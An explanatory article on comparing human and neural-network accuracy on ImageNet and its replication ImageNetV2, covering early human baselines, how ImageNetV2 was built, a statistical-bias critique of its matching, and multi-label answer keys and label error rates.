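# Human accuracy on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and objects in unusual poses

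## What is being compared, and the first human baseline on ImageNet

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested five people and 72 neural networks on ImageNet, the standard benchmark for software that names the object in a photograph, and on a new set of test images that researchers had built to match the original. The people, who had studied ImageNet's categories, lost about one percentage point of accuracy or less on the new images, while the models lost five to eight points. A few other groups have since made similar comparisons, some with household objects in odd places or at odd angles. The size of the difference between people and models depends a good deal on how each group ran its test.

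### The task and its scores

An image classifier takes the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for every category, or class, on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The answer must come from this list, also when a person takes the same test.

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a database that groups synonyms and arranges them from the general to the specific. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that made the collection famous. The organisers picked 1,000 classes for the competition, chosen so that no class sits above another in WordNet's hierarchy. Since 2012 the competition has used about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers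 keep private. Researchers usually report accuracy on the validation set because its labels are public.

Shankar and colleagues count 590 of the classes as objects and the other 410 as animals and other organisms, including 118 dog breeds. (Russakovsky and colleagues put the number of breeds at 120.) Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, count 269 classes of wild animals. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds so that the competition would test fine distinctions. There is no general "dog" class, so someone who recognises every dog but cannot tell one terrier from another will get many of the dog images wrong.

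Each photograph has one label. To assign it, the organisers showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, the definition of a single class and a batch of candidate images, and asked which images contained an object of that class. They kept an image once enough workers agreed. They didn't ask what else was in the picture, so a photograph of a strawberry and an apple may be labelled only "strawberry", and a viewer cannot tell which fruit the label names.

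Top-1 accuracy ignores this problem. It is the share of images on which the single answer given matches the stored label, and "apple" is simply wrong. Top-5 accuracy allows for it by letting the viewer or the model name up to five classes and counting the image as correct if any of them matches. In symbols, write d(i,j) = 0 if the j-th answer for image i matches the stored label and 1 if it does not. The top-5 error over N images is then

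error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(i,j), with j running from 1 to 5,

and top-5 accuracy is 100% minus that error. The competition used top-5 as its only measure from 2012 onward, since top-1 had ranked the entrants in the same order.

Allowing five guesses can be too lenient, though. Shankar and colleagues point out that ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a model that can tell only that an image shows a turtle can list all five and be marked correct. They preferred multi-label accuracy, which accepts any label that reviewers had judged correct for the image.

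A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained or first tested on and the images it is now tested on. ImageNet's training and test photographs came from the same collection procedure, so the ordinary benchmark involves almost no shift. The shift can be slight, as with ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set from the opening result, which researchers made in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could. It is much larger when, for example, someone lays a chair on its side on a bathroom floor and photographs it from above.

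The accuracy drop measures what the shift costs:

accuracy drop = accuracy on the original images − accuracy on the shifted images.

AdvProp, one of the stronger networks that Shankar and colleagues tested, scored 93.6% on the original images and 88.3% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 5.3 percentage points. In what follows, robustness means a small drop rather than a high score.

### Two people and a list of 1,000 classes

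The first serious attempt to measure human accuracy on ImageNet predates ImageNetV2. Russakovsky and colleagues wanted a human score to compare with that of GoogLeNet, the neural network that won the 2014 classification contest. They built a web page that showed one test photograph next to the full list of classes. The list followed ImageNet's hierarchy, so all the motor vehicles were grouped together, and each class name had 13 example photographs from the training set in a row beside it. The person could scroll through the list or search it by text, and then clicked on five classes.

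Even with these aids, the task was extremely hard for anyone without preparation. People usually went wrong by overlooking the right class because they did not know it was on the list. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gave five people the same kind of test with no training and no time limit. Their top-5 accuracy ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81%. They were a convenience sample of staff and friends, so the numbers are only a rough guide to what a beginner can do.

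Russakovsky and colleagues therefore relied on two trained labelers, who studied the classes before the test. One prepared more than the other.

| | Practice images | Test images | Top-5 error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second labeler | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

Both averaged about one image a minute. Many images were obvious at once, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of monkey could take several minutes.

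The first labeler beat GoogLeNet by about 1.7 points (one-sided p = 0.022). The second made roughly twice as many errors as the network, and 48.8% of the second labeler's errors came from failing to spot the right class among the options. Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that a person needs a lot of practice to be competitive on this benchmark. That is plausible, but there was only one person at each level of practice, so we can't separate the effect of training from the difference between two individuals.

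The two labelers both annotated 204 of the images, and their mistakes overlapped surprisingly little. Both were right on 174 images and both were wrong on only 5. If an image counts as correct when either labeler got it right, the human error rate falls to 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. This measure is generous because nobody had to decide who was right when the labelers disagreed, but it suggests that neither was near the limit of human accuracy.

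Russakovsky and colleagues also sorted the first labeler's errors by cause. There were about 76 of them:

- 28 were failures to make a fine distinction, mostly between kinds of animal in plain view. GoogLeNet made only 7 errors of this sort.
- 18 came from not knowing that a class existed. Once someone pointed the class out, it was usually clear that it fitted the image.
- 12 involved photographs with many listed objects and no obvious main one.
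- 4 arose because 13 examples did not show the full range of a class. A labeler who has only seen black Kelpies, for instance, may reject a brown one.

Wrong labels in the dataset account for about five more. The first two groups together make up around 60% of the person's errors. These errors reflect gaps in knowledge of breeds, species and the list, and have little to do with an inability to see what is in the picture.

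GoogLeNet made different kinds of errors. In 22 cases the object was very small or thin, such as a quill in someone's hand, and the person made no errors of this kind. Another 13 images had a photo filter that changed their colour and contrast, and 6 showed the object as a drawing, a toy or a statue. Rarer causes included extreme close-ups and unusual viewpoints, such as a rotated image, and the person did better on these too. These observations are the closest the 2014 study comes to discussing robustness, and they are based on errors in a single test set where unusual viewpoints were too rare to measure.

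### How 5.1% became the line to cross

Researchers came to use the better of the two human scores, a top-5 error of 5.1%, as the baseline. It is the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the 2014 paper who competed against a network on this task. He writes on his website that people jokingly refer to him as the "reference human for ImageNet". In February 2015 He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), at Microsoft Research, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, whose subtitle claimed to surpass "human-level performance". The same month Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), at Google, reported 4.8% in *Batch Normalization* and described it as better than "human raters". Microsoft publicised its result in a post by Richard Eckel, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, which said the system had eclipsed people's ability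 to classify the objects in the challenge. AI Impacts later used 5.1% as the error rate of a trained human and concluded that machines had passed it in 2015.

The 5.1% figure is also less precise than its use as a threshold implies. With 1,500 images, the sampling error is about 1.1 points in either direction, so the same labeler might have had an error rate anywhere from 4% to a little over 6% on a different sample. Microsoft's lead of 0.16 points amounts to two or three photographs in 1,500. The winning entry combined six networks. The best single network in the paper had an error rate of 5.71% on the validation set, which is worse than the labeler's 5.1%.

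He and colleagues qualified the claim in their title. They noted that the 5.1% came from one well-prepared person labelling a sample of the test set, and that a better result on this dataset does not mean that machine vision beats human vision in general. They added that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects, in cases that people find trivial. Their results fit this description. The system made no top-5 errors in 113 classes, and it could name a komondor (a breed of dog) or a coucal (a bird), which few people can. Yet it missed 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

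The comparison also depended on which people were tested and how the answers were scored. When Shankar and colleagues later tested five trained people using multi-label accuracy, all five did better than the models of early 2015, by 3% to 9%.

### Why a level cannot show robustness

Even if the 5.1% error rate were exact and typical of trained people, it would not show how robust they are. The 2014 experiment measured top-5 accuracy, 94.9%, on one set of images, and measuring a drop in accuracy requires a second set. A person who scores 94.9% on the original images might score 94% on a shifted set, or 80%. The 2015 claims about models have the same gap. An error of 4.94% on ImageNet's test images shows how well a model does on photographs collected like those it learned from, but not how much its accuracy would drop on a shifted set.

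A model can be more accurate than a person on the original images and still lose more accuracy on new ones. In the 2020 study, the least accurate of the five people scored below the best model on the original images but above it on ImageNetV2, because the model's accuracy fell by several points and the person's by less than one.

To measure how much human accuracy drops between the original images and a shifted set, the same people have to label both, or at least groups that the researchers have good reason to consider equivalent. The two labelers of 2014 used the same interface on the same benchmark, and their error rates differed by 6.9 points. If the first had labeled the original images and the second a shifted set, human accuracy could have appeared to drop by about seven points even if the shift had no effect. That is as large as the models' drops in the opening result.

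To make a sound comparison, researchers therefore start by choosing the shifted images and describing any unintended differences from the originals. They then decide which answers count as correct, using the same rule for both image sets and for people and models. They test people, either trained experts or crowd workers, on both sets, and record how much the participants practised, how long they saw each image and whether they had to choose from a list. Finally, they calculate the drop in accuracy for people and for models on the same scale, with a margin of error for each.

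## How ImageNetV2 was built and why models score lower on it

For years researchers compared their models on the same 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and many adjusted their models until they did well on those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the scores would be as high on new photographs. They repeated the steps that had produced the validation set, which was the easiest part of ImageNet to reproduce because almost all of its photographs come from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They collected 10,000 new images, ten for each class.

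### Finding the photographs

The team searched Flickr for every WordNet synonym of each class name. They began with photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, the year after the final release of the 2012 competition data. They chose this year over ImageNet's own period because ImageNet might already have used up most of the good photographs from that period, and some of the rest might be near-copies of images in the old sets. However, the later dates could introduce a shift due to time.

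The team sorted the Flickr results by upload date. Flickr can also sort by "relevance" or "interestingness", but it may compute these rankings with models trained on ImageNet, which would favour photographs that existing models already recognise. The first searches took up to 100 photographs per class. If a class had too few usable photographs, the team added a word from the parent class to the search, raised the limit to 200, extended the period to July 2014, and finally tried other search words and translations. The searches produced 208,145 candidate photographs.

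Sorting by date produced many photographs of the same event. The class "horizontal bar", for example, contained many near-identical pictures from the 2012 Olympics. The team used three measures of image similarity to find near-duplicates among the candidates and between the candidates and the old images, and checked the closest pairs by eye before removing them.

### What the crowd workers did

Many photographs in search results are blurred or have little to do with the search term, so, as with ImageNet, workers on Mechanical Turk filtered them one class at a time. In each grid of 48 images, they ticked every photograph that contained the object, even if it was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered, and left out drawings and paintings.

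At least ten workers saw each image, and the image's selection frequency is the share of them who ticked it as showing the named class. Their task is much easier than the models' because they only have to decide whether an image matches a given class name. A low selection frequency can mean that the object is hard to make out, that the label is wrong, or that the workers misunderstood the class. For example, many took "nail", the metal fastener, to mean fingernails, and so passed over correctly labelled photographs.

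Every grid also contained at least six images from the original validation set, three of the target class and three of a similar class. The same workers therefore rated old and new images, and the old ones had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Recht and colleagues needed this comparison because they could not rehire the workers of 2010 to 2012, and because ImageNet's organisers had not published the exact level of agreement they required for each class.

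### The three versions

From the same pool of candidates the team drew three test sets, each with ten images per class:

- **MatchedFrequency** follows the original validation set. For each class, the team sorted the old images into five bins by selection frequency (0 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and so on) and drew new images in the same proportions. If half of the old images of a class were in the top bin, five of the ten new ones came from the top bin too.
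- **Threshold0.7** contains images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7.
- **TopImages** contains the ten images of each class with the highest selection frequency.

The authors then looked through every image themselves, next to a sample of the originals, and replaced any that were wrong, unclear or near-duplicates. At one stage about half of the "great white shark" images showed statues or museum replicas, which were rarer in the original set, so they swapped some of them for live sharks. The review of MatchedFrequency took 33 rounds and raised a standard network's accuracy by about four points, so it can't have caused the drop. They ran no models on the new images until they had finished, to keep the choice of images independent of existing models.

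| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) | Average change in top-5 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original validation set | 0.71 | – | – |
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 |

"ImageNetV2" without further detail usually means MatchedFrequency, one of three versions. Average top-1 accuracy varies by 14 points between the versions, even though all three come from the same searches and the same workers, and the authors checked the labels in each. Accuracy varies by about as much among nearly all the neural networks in the study.

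### How much accuracy the models lost

Recht and colleagues tested 67 models, from methods that predate neural networks on this task to the best networks of 2018, and all of them did worse on MatchedFrequency than on the old images. PNASNet, the most accurate on the old images, fell from 82.9% to 72.2% in top-1 accuracy. ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell from 76.1% to 63.3%, and AlexNet, one of the earliest networks tested, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The neural networks lost 10.3 to 13.6 points, which later papers usually quote as 11 to 14.

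PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96.2% on the original benchmark to 90.1% on ImageNetV2. The winner of the 2013 competition scored 89% on the original benchmark, so the drop is equivalent to about five years of progress. It is much too large to be chance, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is at most about one percentage point in either direction.

The drops were also very regular. For the neural networks, a straight line gives a good estimate of a model's new top-1 accuracy from its old one:

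new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A model that scores 70% on the old images should score about 57.5% on the new ones, a drop of 12.5 points. A model that scores 80% should drop 11.4 points, to about 68.6%, so the better model loses slightly less. The slope of the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of 1.07 to 1.19. The models' ranking hardly changed.

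Recht and colleagues show how such a pattern can arise if the new images are simply harder. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ and each model a skill s, and the model gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

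In this model, a new test set changes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of image difficulty but not the models' skills. If the inverse of Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, is applied to every accuracy, the old and new scores lie on a straight line and the models keep their order. The real scores fit such a line well, even those of the weakest methods, which got only 21% of the old images right. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" offers this model as an illustration and does not claim that it is the true explanation.

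### Why tuning to the old images is an unlikely cause

The obvious possible explanation for the lower scores was overuse of the validation set. Researchers try many designs and settings and keep the ones that score best, and some of those will have scored well by luck on the set's 50,000 images. That luck does not carry over to new photographs, so scores would drop even if the new images were no harder.

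But this kind of tuning builds up over time. Later models are generally more accurate and come from more rounds of trial and selection, so more of their score should be luck and they should lose more on new images. If half of the rise from 70% to 80% on the old images were luck, accuracy on the new images would rise by only five points, a slope of 0.5. The measured rise is about 11 points. CIFAR-10 is a smaller benchmark that has probably seen more tuning because it is cheaper to experiment on, yet its slope was even steeper, at 1.69, when the team rebuilt it in the same way.

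A further experiment agrees with this. The team retrained ResNet-50 five times, each time moving the validation images into the training data and holding back 50,000 different training images for the test. Top-5 accuracy on the held-back images was between 92.5% and 92.6%, practically the same as on the original validation set. On the new images it was 84.7%. If tuning had made the validation set unusually easy for this network, its accuracy should have fallen on other images from the old collection too. (Researchers also tune models to the training images, so this check is not perfect.)

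The slope of the line would not reveal tuning that had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Recht and colleagues say that ruling this out would need an untouched test set from the original collection. They think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder because of small differences in how people selected them, even though they had matched the images on selection frequency to prevent this.

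### The argument that noisy votes let in harder images

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argues that the matching was flawed. An image's true selection frequency is the share of all possible workers who would select it. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of that share, and the errors do not cancel out when the two groups of images differ to begin with. The original images had already passed ImageNet's filter, whereas the Flickr candidates came straight from a search and included many more poor ones.

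An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 90% of workers would tick a clear image and 60% would tick a murky one. There are 1,000 original images, mostly clear, and 1,000 candidates, half of them murky. Ten workers vote on each image, and we look only at images with exactly eight ticks. By the binomial formula, about 19% of clear images and 12% of murky ones get this result.

| Invented example | Original images | Flickr candidates |
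|---|---|---|
| Clear images | 900 | 500 |
| Murky images | 100 | 500 |
| Clear images with 8 of 10 ticks | 174 | 97 |
| Murky images with 8 of 10 ticks | 12 | 60 |
| Average true selection frequency of the images with 8 ticks | 88% | 78% |

If someone replaces an original image with a candidate that also got eight ticks, the share of workers who would tick the new image is, on average, ten percentage points lower. This difference doesn't show in the votes already collected, because both images scored 0.8, but it would show if a fresh group of workers voted.

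The error shrinks as more workers rate each image. Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple case in which the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, with parameters α and β for the candidates and α + 1 and β for the original images. If n workers rate each image, the matched set is a mixture in which a share n/(n + α + β) has the original distribution and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered candidates. With α = β = 2, the rest makes up 29% of the matched set with ten workers and 9% with 40.

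Engstrom and colleagues then collected new votes from 40 workers per image, mixing original and new photographs in the same grids. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, a gap of 4.5 points, whereas the new images had been two points ahead in the 2019 votes. Both averages were higher than in 2019, probably because the team only admitted workers with a good record and put more good photographs in each grid. These changes should not have favoured either set, since the workers could not tell which images came from which.

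Engstrom and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the 2019 votes. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the models' accuracy drop grew from about 12 points to 14. When they matched with one group of workers and measured with another, the average selection frequency of the new images fell from 0.71 to 0.69. When they first removed candidates that few workers in a separate group had ticked, accuracy on the matched set rose by about three points, although the votes used for matching looked the same as before. We'd expect all three results if noise had let in harder images.

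### How much of the drop is left

To estimate how much of the drop the bias explains, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original set, and then recalculated the models' accuracy. The total drop splits into two parts:

total drop = drop that remains after reweighting + drop due to selection frequency.

With the 40 votes uncorrected, the drop fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. But even 40 votes contain some noise, so this figure still has a weaker form of the same bias. The jackknife, a standard correction that leaves out one worker at a time and tracks how the estimate changes, lowered the drop to 4.6 points. Finally, a statistical model of the true selection frequencies and of how accuracy depends on them gave the headline estimate that **3.6 ± 1.5 points** of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 remain, with selection frequency accounting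 for the other 8.1.

The evidence that the bias exists is strong, since a fresh set of votes showed the gap that the argument predicted. Its exact size is less certain, because the 3.6 depends on the fitted model and the three methods give estimates between 3.6 and 5.7. The true remainder may be smaller still. Some workers tick more freely than others whatever the image shows, and the correction doesn't account for this. The original images have also passed two rounds of human judgement, ImageNet's and the replication's, while the new ones have passed only the second.

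The correction also lowers the slope of the line from 1.13 ± 0.05 in this analysis to 1.01 ± 0.09, so it is no longer clear that better models lose less accuracy on the new images. The argument against tuning as the explanation for the lower scores is weaker but still holds, because models that gain accuracy on the old images still gain about as much on the new ones.

The two teams disagree less than the title of the 2020 paper might suggest, since both conclude that the new images are harder and that models are sensitive to selection frequency. Recht and colleagues see this sensitivity as a weakness, because a small change in how people choose the photographs should not lower a good classifier's accuracy by 12 points. Engstrom and colleagues stress that most of the 12 points come from a fault in the matching, so the drop is a poor measure of how models handle a faithful copy of ImageNet.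 They analysed only MatchedFrequency, so their work does not explain why models also lost three points on Threshold0.7, whose measured selection frequency of 0.85 was well above that of the original set. That figure must be somewhat too high, since the team picked the images for their high scores, but nobody has corrected it in the same way.

The study by Shankar and colleagues, published the same year as the bias paper, tests people instead of correcting the selection frequencies. All four makers of ImageNetV2 worked on it.

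### Harder, or only different

Selection frequency is an imperfect measure of difficulty. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) compared it with ResNet-50's accuracy on each class and found that the two generally rose together, but with many exceptions. The comparison suggests that selection frequency is least reliable for classes that need fine distinctions and for images with several objects. Two sets of images could therefore have the same selection frequencies and still differ in difficulty.

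The old and new photographs could also differ in what they show. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) used an automated tool to describe these differences in words. In the class "dining table", far more of the new images show people posing for a picture. In "horizontal bar", more show men's gymnastics, including the high bar event at the 2012 Olympics, which took place after ImageNet's photographs were collected. This difference remained even after Recht and colleagues removed near-duplicates. Such differences don't make the new set harder for a person, and the comparison does not show how much they lower the models' accuracy.

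Part of the drop may come from scoring. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) tested 315 models and found that the gap between the two sets shrinks substantially when the scoring allows for images with several valid labels, which are more common in ImageNetV2. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) also describes an earlier analysis that found a less steep drop after accounting for the models' uncertainty. Wrong labels contribute too. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 36 models averaged 72% on the whole of ImageNetV2, but only 23% on a subset that a filter had picked out as hard and 45% on the images in that subset with verified labels.

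We can't simply add up the effects of these explanations. An image with three objects in it may have a low selection frequency because workers overlooked the labeled one, and then the corrections for selection frequency and for multiple labels would both count the same lost accuracy.

### What each explanation predicts for people

If models score lower on ImageNetV2 because researchers tuned them to the original ImageNet images, people should not lose accuracy, since they were not tuned this way. People should also do about equally well on both sets if the new images differ only in ways that make them harder for models, such as a change in the usual background. If the cause is that more of the new images show several objects, people should lose top-1 accuracy, because they too must guess which object the label names, but most of the loss should disappear under multi-label scoring.

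If the new images are less recognisable, people should lose accuracy however their answers are scored, but it is harder to say how much. The 4.5-point gap in selection frequency does not imply a 4.5-point drop in accuracy, because ticking photographs in a grid of 48 is a different task from choosing one of 1,000 classes for a single photograph. A hurried crowd worker may miss a small object or misread the class name, while a trained labeler with enough time may avoid both mistakes.

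Recht and colleagues had an early hint from CIFAR-10, where people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the original ones. But CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, so knowledge of breeds and species hardly matters. On ImageNet itself, the accuracy of Shankar and colleagues' trained labelers dropped by about a point or less, so the new images are unlikely to be much harder to recognise. This is compatible with the finding about noisy votes, because fewer crowd workers may select the new images even if an expert with enough time can name the objects in them just as well.

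## Deciding which answers count as correct

If more photographs in ImageNetV2 than in the original ImageNet validation set show several objects, part of the models' drop in accuracy comes from counting only one label as correct, not from failures to recognise objects. Testing this requires a list of every correct label for each photograph. Such a list also makes the comparison with people fairer, because people are at a disadvantage when only one label counts.

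### How a single label favours models

In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs, 80 show one object from ImageNet's list and 20 show two. A person recognises every object but cannot know which of the two was labelled, and so picks the labelled one half the time. The person's top-1 accuracy is (80 + 10) / 100 = 90%. A model gets 76 of the 80 single-object photographs right and correctly identifies one of the two objects in 19 of the other 20. It has learned from the training images which object is usually labelled, so 15 of those 19 answers match the label. Its accuracy is (76 + 15) / 100 = 91%, higher than the person's, even though it misidentified objects in five photographs and the person misidentified none.

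*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) found this kind of learning in real models. More than three quarters of the photographs that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Choosing one of the correct labels at random would match the stored label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time, but Noisy Student, one of the best networks of 2020, matched it 71% of the time. The best networks also beat random choice across 253 classes that often appear together or overlap.

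*From ImageNet to Image Classification* asked annotators to pick the main object in 2,156 photographs that contained several. In 650 of them, most annotators picked a different object from the labeled one, yet models still predicted the label with high accuracy. Naming the most prominent object, as a person would, may explain some of the models' agreement with the labels, but not their accuracy on these 650 photographs.

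Multi-label accuracy takes this advantage away by accepting any label that reviewers judged correct. If aᵢ is the single answer given for image i, and Yᵢ is the set of labels that reviewers accepted for it, then over N images

multi-label accuracy = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[aᵢ ∈ Yᵢ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the answer is in the set and 0 if it is not. Top-1 accuracy is the same formula with only the stored label in each set. In the example above, the person's multi-label accuracy is 100% and the model's is 95%.

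### Why a photograph can have several correct labels

Shankar and colleagues adopted multi-label accuracy partly because many photographs contain several objects from ImageNet's list of classes, such as a desk with a screen and a mug on it.

Classes also overlap. A tusker is an animal with tusks, so most photographs of an African elephant fit both "African elephant" and "tusker". ImageNet's organisers made sure that no class sits above another in WordNet, but two classes can still describe the same animal. A few pairs are practically identical: Beyer and colleagues list "sunglass" and "sunglasses", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile". (ObjectNet has its own list of classes, so its users must also decide how these correspond to ImageNet's.)

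Finally, some photographs are ambiguous. A beach with open water behind it may be a lakeshore or a seashore, and if nothing in the photograph shows which, it makes little sense to mark either answer wrong.

A label error is a different problem, because the stored label doesn't match anything in the picture. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows a suspension bridge labelled "pier" and a sidewinder labelled as a Saharan horned viper. The two snakes look nearly the same to a non-expert, and the team identified this one only after tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Multi-label accuracy helps with label errors only if reviewers can remove the stored label as well as add others.

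### How four teams made better keys

Shankar and colleagues collected the predictions of 72 models on 40,683 images from the original validation set and ImageNetV2. The models produced 182,597 different image-label pairs, about 4.5 per image, and people who knew the classes well decided which were correct. They found more than one correct label for 18.3% of the validation images. The main strength of this answer key is that it covers both image sets under the same procedure.

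Beyer and colleagues made their "Reassessed Labels" (ReaL) for the original ImageNet validation set only. Five computer vision experts labeled 256 images, and the team used those labels to choose six of 19 models that together proposed 97.1% of the correct labels. Only 28.3% of the six models' proposals were correct, so people had to pick out the correct ones.

Beyer and colleagues kept the stored label without further review if all six models agreed with it. That left 24,889 images to review. Five crowd workers saw each of these with up to eight candidate labels and answered yes, no or maybe for each label. They were told to answer yes or no only if they were 95% sure. The team split images with more than eight candidates into several tasks, then used Dawid and Skene's statistical method to estimate each worker's reliability and weight the votes accordingly. For animals, the team counted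 the stored label as a sixth vote, because ImageNet's original labels drew indirectly on expert websites and ordinary workers often can't tell species apart. This process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because none of their labels survived.

Anzaku et al. adapted this method to relabel the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2. They used a single strong model, EVA-02, to get the 20 most likely labels for each image, and two annotators from a pool of 14 ticked the ones they could see. If both chose exactly the same labels and these included the original label, the image needed no further review. The other 6,425 images went to five more experienced annotators, who saw the earlier choices already ticked and could change them. After this review, 47.9% of the 10,000 images had at least two labels and 1.3% had none.

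For ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues re-annotated all 50,000 validation images. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes. Before labelling a group, they looked at its images and rewrote class names and definitions that did not fit. They then drew a box around each object that stood out at first sight. The team had first tried to label everything, but stopped because the result depended on how far each annotator zoomed in. Volkov and colleagues describe the work as "from scratch", though the annotators saw suggestions from two models, which they could ignore. A second round of checks is still under way.

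| Key | Images covered | Labels on offer | Images with more than one correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 40,683 from both sets | Predictions of 72 models | 18.3% of the validation images |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | Original validation set, about half of it reviewed | Stored label and predictions of six models | 14.9% |
| Anzaku et al. | ImageNetV2 | Top 20 predictions of one model | 47.9% |
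| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | Original validation set | Any class, with model suggestions | 33.3% |

Three of these keys cover the same original photographs, but the share of photographs with several correct labels differs between them by up to a factor of two. Much of the difference comes from the labelling procedure. For ReaL, nobody reviewed half of the images, so those could not gain a second label, while about 29% of the reviewed images ended up with more than one. ReImageNet's annotators looked at every image and began by labelling even very small objects. The shares of multi-label images in two sets are therefore comparable only if the same people labelled both sets in the same way.

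### How proposed labels influence the reviewers

With 1,000 classes to remember, reviewers need a list, but the list affects what they accept. ImageNet's original workers saw one class at a time. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* criticises this design because people asked to confirm a single label tend to accept it if it seems to fit, without knowing that another class fits better. Beyer and colleagues cite a feather boa that workers accepted as a "quill" and a school bus they accepted as a "passenger car". For this reason, they showed their own raters several candidate labels together.

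Models suggested the labels in all four projects, so they still influenced which answers counted as correct, even when reviewers saw several labels. Accepting a doubtful label because it is on the list favors models, since it is the kind of answer they give. A correct answer that no model gave may be missing from the list. A person who names a half-hidden mug, for example, will then be marked wrong unless someone also reviews the labels that only people gave.

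The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have nudged their annotators. In an earlier project, the same group showed its annotators the answers of GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, for difficult images on which they had disagreed with it. The annotators adopted or added the model's answer in about half of the cases. The group treats these changes as corrections, and many surely were, but nobody checked how many annotators had simply been persuaded. The pre-ticked boxes in the key for ImageNetV2 could have had a similar effect, because leaving a doubtful label in place took no effort.

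An answer key can also mark a model's correct answers as wrong. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed the mistakes that the best models still made under multi-label scoring, where their accuracy was about 97%. Nearly half of these turned out to be correct answers, although 40% were obviously wrong to the reviewers. A key built from older models' predictions therefore needs another review whenever a new model or a person gives an answer that nobody has judged.

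### How many labels are wrong

Volkov and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in the original validation set at about 12%. Their counts split into three groups:

- 1,886 photographs contain nothing from ImageNet's list.
- 2,763 show one listed class, but not the one in the label.
- 1,387 show several listed classes, none of which is the one in the label.

Only 57% of the photographs show a single listed class that matches the stored label. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, a preprint by Haolin Guo, used the same annotations but left out the 2% of images the annotators were unsure about. By Guo's count, 11.1% of the labels are wrong, and another 30% of the images have a correct label but show several labelled objects.

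The share of wrong labels is higher under ReaL, at 15.7%, mainly because it includes images for which raters accepted no label. The two keys agree on whether the stored label is right for 86% of the images. The label is wrong under both for 3,008 images, or about 6%, which is a reasonable estimate of the clear errors. Many of the other disputed labels depend on how a reviewer defines a class or on knowledge of species. Luccioni and Rolnick worked with ecologists to check the labels for wild animals and found that 12% were wrong, and more than 90% in some classes.

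Wrong labels can lower people's scores more than models', because a model that has learned the errors is marked right where a person who correctly names the object is marked wrong. Volkov and colleagues' published accuracies for EVA-02 allow a rough check. Under the stored labels, EVA-02 was right on 91.33% of the 48,114 photographs that contain a listed class, or about 43,940. Under the new labels, it was right on about 42,570 of the photographs whose stored label is valid. The difference of about 1,370 must come from the 4,150 photographs whose stored label is wrong. So EVA-02 gave the wrong stored label on at least about a third of them, probably because the training photographs contain similar errors.

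This may also explain why correcting the labels helps some models more than others. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the stored labels with their own, EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's labels, gained only 0.05 points, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, gained 5.1. People are probably more like GPT-5.4 in this respect, since most have never seen ImageNet's labels.

### Does ImageNetV2 have more wrong or multiple labels?

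The evidence doesn't suggest that ImageNetV2 has more wrong labels than the original ImageNet images. Guo applied the answer key from Anzaku et al. and found that 11.9% of ImageNetV2's labels are wrong. For the original images, the figure is 11.1% according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL, whose method is closer to that of Anzaku et al. ImageNetV2's makers checked every photograph themselves, which is consistent with these results.

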